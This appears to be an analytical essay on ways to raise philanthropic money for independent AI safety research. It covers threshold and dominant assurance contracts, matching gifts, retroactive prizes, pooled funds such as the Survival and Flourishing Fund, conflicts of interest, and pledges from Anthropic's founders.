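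Trump objects to measures that could hold the industry back. A public research fund would require nothing of developers, so it might face less resistance than a levy or strict liability. But ARI's plan pays for examiners, not research, and press accounts of the bills in Congress don't mention a research fund.

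## Proposals for raising voluntary funding

While Congress debates bills that contain no research fund, safety researchers outside the AI companies will keep depending on donations. Some proposals try to persuade donors who are waiting for someone else to pay. Others help donors who can't judge research or predict which of it will work. Still others aim to reduce the field's dependence on a few wealthy donors and on the AI industry.

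### Threshold pledges

Suppose a project to monitor AI agents needs $1 million, and ten donors each think it is worth $150,000 to them. The project should go ahead, because together they value it at $1.5 million. No donor will pay the whole $1 million for a benefit of $150,000. If they split the cost equally, each pays $100,000 for a net gain of $50,000. But a donor who sends $100,000 first may lose it if the others don't follow and the project is never finished.

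An assurance contract removes that risk. Each donor pledges $100,000, and the organiser collects the money only if all ten pledge.

| One donor's choice | The other nine all commit | At least one other donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Gives $100,000 outright | +$50,000 | −$100,000 |
| Signs a threshold pledge | +$50,000 | 0 |
| Signs a threshold pledge with a $5,000 bonus if the drive fails | +$50,000 | +$5,000 |
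| Refuses | 0 | 0 |

Signing an ordinary threshold pledge can't leave a donor worse off. She also can't free-ride by refusing to sign, because the project won't happen without her.

The contract can still fail if donors understate how much they value the project. Suppose the organiser asks each donor for a valuation and charges them in proportion to their answers. If two donors claim that the project is worth only $50,000 to them, they pay about $38,500 each and the eight honest donors pay about $115,400 each. Lying saves each of the two more than $60,000. If six donors lie, the stated valuations add up to only $900,000, and the organiser abandons a project actually worth $1.5 million to the donors.

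Donors may also expect someone else to cover a shortfall. If nine have signed, the tenth may think a large foundation might fund the project should the drive fail. She gains $50,000 by signing, but $150,000 if she refuses and the foundation pays. Refusing has the higher expected gain if she thinks the chance that the foundation will pay is above one in three, which is easy to believe in a field where one funder supplies more than half the money.

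The organiser could let eight of the ten donors pay $125,000 each, so that one refusal wouldn't stop the project. But then each donor would hope to be one of the two who don't pay.

The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract in 1998. It adds a bonus for everyone who signed if the drive fails, as in the third row of the table. When the project needs all ten donors, signing is now better for each of them than refusing, whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a choice "dominant". If all ten see that signing is better, they all sign and the organiser pays no bonuses. But an organiser who has overestimated what the project is worth to donors may have to pay up to nine bonuses, or $45,000. Some people may also sign only because they expect the drive to fail.

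Evidence from real appeals suggests that refunds modestly increase donations. John List and David Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 Florida households asking for money to buy computers for a university research centre. Promising to return the money if the appeal missed its target increased contributions by about 20%. Telling people that the centre already had 67% of the money, instead of 10%, increased contributions nearly sixfold. Bonuses have worked in laboratory games. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) found that paying them only to people who pledged early was about as effective as paying them to everyone.

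Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors fund AI safety projects together, has used a conditional pledge. Manifund reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered $10 million for the first round if other funders also gave $10 million. The other offers on the launch list totaled about $14 million, already above the threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether Tallinn's condition persuaded anyone to contribute. About $2 million of the $14 million came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which was closing and had to spend its remaining money.

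### Matching

A matching donor promises to add to other people's gifts, usually dollar for dollar. This makes giving more attractive but doesn't by itself overcome free-riding. If each dollar spent on the monitoring project brings a donor 15 cents of benefit, a one-to-one match raises that to 30 cents. A donor who cared only about her own benefit would still refuse unless the match were nearly six to one.

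Most donors also care about other people, so experiments are a better guide than this arithmetic. Dean Karlan and John List (2007) wrote to about 50,000 past supporters of an American political nonprofit. Offering to match donations raised the amount given per letter by 19%, but a three-to-one match worked no better than a one-to-one match.

Suppose an appeal would raise $100,000 without a match and $119,000 with one. The matching donor gives another $119,000. If that donor would have given the money anyway, the match has raised only an extra $19,000, about 16 cents per dollar of matching money.

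Announcing a large gift may raise more than using it to match donations. In an appeal to Munich opera-goers, Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul (2011) found that mentioning a €60,000 gift raised the average donation from about €74 to €132. Offering the same money as a one-to-one match raised it to only about €92. People may have taken the gift as a sign that the charity was good, and such a sign would matter even more for AI research that donors can't assess themselves.

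A match can also bring gifts forward without increasing the total. Stephan Meier (2007) found that students at the University of Zurich were more likely to give while a match was on offer but less likely afterwards, and the later fall outweighed the earlier gain. These experiments tested small gifts to familiar causes, so foundations may respond differently.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for Tallinn and other donors, lets applicants ask for part of a grant as a match, and favours those who do. Its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of a charity that asks for $2 for every $1 it raises, up to $50,000 raised, and so could receive up to $100,000.

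The rules make it hard to know how much of the $50,000 is new. Gifts that donors promised before the match was announced still count if the money arrives afterwards, even if the donors don't know about the match. If donors had already promised $40,000, the charity could claim the full $100,000 even though the match had attracted at most $10,000 in new gifts. In outlining its formula, the fund allows for charities that don't claim all their matching money, but doesn't mention a discount for gifts already promised. The fund also matches partial amounts, so its pledges don't guarantee that a project will reach its target.

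Besides raising money, the fund aims to make charities less dependent on the fund's support. A charity can exclude a regular large donor from the match so that it has to look for new donors.

### Paying for results

Retroactive funding is payment for work after its value has become clear. Suppose a research project would cost $20,000 and has a one in four chance of success. A funder who promises $80,000 if it succeeds is offering the researcher $20,000 on average, enough to cover the cost. The funder pays nothing if the project fails, so the researcher bears the risk. Someone who can't go unpaid for months would have to find an investor to cover the costs in return for a share of the payment.

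Judges of preventive work can check whether a paper's reasoning is sound, but not how much the paper lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Paying for success also gives researchers no extra financial reason to be careful, because a researcher whose work accidentally helped someone build a more dangerous system would get nothing, just like one whose experiment had failed.

The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for some research in this way. Corrigibility is the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. According to Manifund, the fund paid $27,000 for existing work in July 2026 and $48,000 in September, and hoped to award more than $60,000 in December. Researchers don't need to apply for these prizes, according to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026). The fund's manager, Max Harms, wrote in a comment on the announcement that he had set aside some of the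 money for a critic of corrigibility, so researchers don't have to agree with him to win.

Prizes for work finished before the researchers had heard of the fund can't have caused that work, but they can still encourage more of it if researchers come to expect payment. Many researchers need money before they can do the work, and the fund has also made ordinary grants. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports that more than 100 applicants asked for about $2.5 million, and eight received a total of $132,000. Harms thought many of the other applicants deserved funding too.

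A contest announced in advance gives researchers more reason to take up a problem. AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work on two alignment problems, but warned that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. It received 118 entries and paid seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, plus five of $1,000. The sponsor could hold back money when no entry merited the top prize, but more than 100 entries won nothing.

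Prizes work best when judges can easily check the result. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering $5–20 million for getting leading AI developers to start inspecting one another under independent supervision. Before a model's release, the inspectors would look for security risks, such as the possibility that the model could escape its closed testing environment.

Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for the prize and will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to $5 million more. If others gave $4 million, he would add $2 million and the prize would be $11 million. Others would have to give $10 million for him to add the full $5 million.

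Anyone could check whether an inspection had happened, though judging whether it was thorough would be harder. Even $20 million is trivial for a company like Anthropic, which investors valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public, so the prize is more likely to motivate the people who would have to negotiate and organise the inspections. They would have costs long before they won anything, and the fund says it will consider advance grants.

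IFP, a think tank, recommends philanthropic prizes for technology that verifies how others are using or developing AI. It also wants the government to help create places to test such hardware, which would let judges compare entries directly.

### Letting someone else choose

A donor who can't judge technical work can pay into a pooled fund and let specialists choose the projects. Longview Philanthropy, for example, made six grants from its public fund in 2025. It reports on its private funds only to their donors, which lets it support confidential projects but makes it harder for outsiders to check its choices.

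Founders Pledge made five AI grants in the first half of 2026 to help regulators test AI models for the right risks and to make the institutions that use those tests harder to dismantle (Founders Pledge, 2026). Lightcone Commons charges a 5% fee on top of each grant, including 2% for its evaluators. The fee on a $100,000 grant is $5,000, which is probably much less than a donor would pay to hire an expert.

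Donors who delegate still have to judge the people who choose the grants. Harms is an experienced alignment researcher, but in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* he says that this is his first time making grants and that he manages the fund alone. An organisation's independence can matter as much as its expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by AI companies, took over the AI Safety Fund after the fund's outside manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in 2025 that it was closing. The Forum now manages money for research on the dangers of its founders' products.

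The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the judgments of several part-time evaluators. For each applicant, an evaluator estimates how valuable the next dollar would be at every possible grant size. Suppose an evaluator has $300,000 to allocate between a laboratory and a policy group. The evaluator scores the laboratory's first $100,000 at 10 points per dollar and anything beyond that at 2, and scores the policy group's first $200,000 at 5. The fund's software would give the laboratory $100,000 and the policy group $200,000. According to the fund's announcement of an earlier round, the donors decide how much to rely on each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts.

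An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund can win money without convincing every group of evaluators. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $165,000 for a network of technical researchers. One group recommended $97,000, another $43,000 and a third nothing, while the remaining $25,000 came from a category labelled "Mean". A committee that required agreement might have rejected the application. The fund also publishes recommendations beyond what its own donors will pay for, so other donors can use the evaluators' work for free.

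### What went wrong in 2026

The method depends on evaluators expressing their views accurately. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of the evaluators, argues that they often didn't in 2026. One evaluator's figures initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, which wasn't that person's view. Several people may have left the settings for matching pledges at their defaults. The post also complains of lost notes, far more work than the promised 30 hours, and a five-month wait between the application deadline and the funding decisions. Its author still guessed that the grants achieved more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget.

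Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals. It found four damaged notes in its records. It also pointed to Speculation Grants, which let urgent applicants get funding without waiting for the main round. About 40 people, called Speculators, can each approve these grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and they approved more than $8 million in April and May.

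The company also confused evaluators about who made the final decision. It asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 grants and at first described them as a body that could approve or veto proposals. It later said, in *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), that their opinions weren't binding, but that the company could refuse to handle a grant it thought too risky. It had chosen the panel from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, so some members may have been commenting on competitors.

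The results were also hard to predict, so applicants could hardly have planned their budgets around the fund's forecast. The fund expected to recommend $2–4 million through its "Freedom" group of evaluators but recommended $31.2 million.

### Conflicts of interest

A fund with many donors still isn't independent if they all own shares in the same industry. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes its direct financial motive to make AI policy grants that raise the value of the shares, but it also makes grants to the foundation and may still want the shares to do well for the charity's sake. Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

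The Astralis Foundation goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It also says no single donor dominates its funding. But Manifund's description of the refusal policy doesn't mention investors in AI companies, who may have just as much to gain from light regulation.

Tallinn is one such investor. He stood to make billions from Anthropic's stock market listing, according to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, an Estonian report of a Wall Street Journal article. People who know him say he believed that if he hadn't invested, someone less concerned about safety would have. His stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development and stricter liability laws, which could reduce the value of his shares. That is some evidence that his investments don't determine his giving,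 but a charity that depends on him might still hesitate to criticise Anthropic.

### Pledges from AI wealth

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the founders can withdraw the pledge and that its value depends on the share price.

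Much of the money may go to causes such as global health and animal welfare. If the founders gave 1% of the $112 billion to external AI safety research over ten years, that would add $112 million a year, about 6% of what philanthropists planned to spend in 2026. Giving 5% would add $560 million a year, roughly as much as philanthropists gave in 2025.

Anthropic also matches employees' gifts at up to three to one, so a $10,000 gift could become $40,000. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Coefficient Giving and Longview are trying to attract wealthy donors by advising them on where to give, which could help those employees put their money to use sooner. The historian Benjamin Soskis sees reason to expect people who made their money in AI to give more urgently than those who made earlier fortunes, although he finds few technology executives have "actually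 managed to empty the safe".

### New money and redirected money

A gift is new money for AI safety if the donor would otherwise have kept it or given it to another cause. By that standard, pledges from people who have recently become rich have the most potential. Whether most of the other methods raise new money depends on what the donors would have done without them.

| Method | Adds money to the field if | Only redirects money if |
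|---|---|---|
| Threshold pledge | Donors were holding back until others joined | Donors cut other safety grants to pay for it |
| Match | It attracts gifts from outside the field | It rewards gifts already on the way |
| Prize or retroactive payment | The sponsor wouldn't have paid for unfinished work | The sponsor cuts its ordinary grants |
| Pooled fund or donor advice | It brings in people who didn't know where to give | Existing donors change who chooses for them |
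| Founder or staff pledge | The donors choose AI safety over other uses | They would have funded AI safety anyway |

Conflict-of-interest rules usually turn money away, although they could attract donors who distrust the industry.

The Alignment Project gives some support for announcing large commitments early. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million and gained another £12 million and new partners before announcing its first awards. This fits List and Lucking-Reiley's finding about early money, but nobody knows whether the later partners would have funded similar research anyway.

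The recent growth in pooled funding probably includes less new money than it seems to. Dustin Moskovitz supplied $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, but he might otherwise have given the same sum to AI safety through Coefficient Giving. Even so, giving it through the Fund let different evaluators help decide how to spend it, and gave researchers whom Coefficient Giving had turned down another chance.
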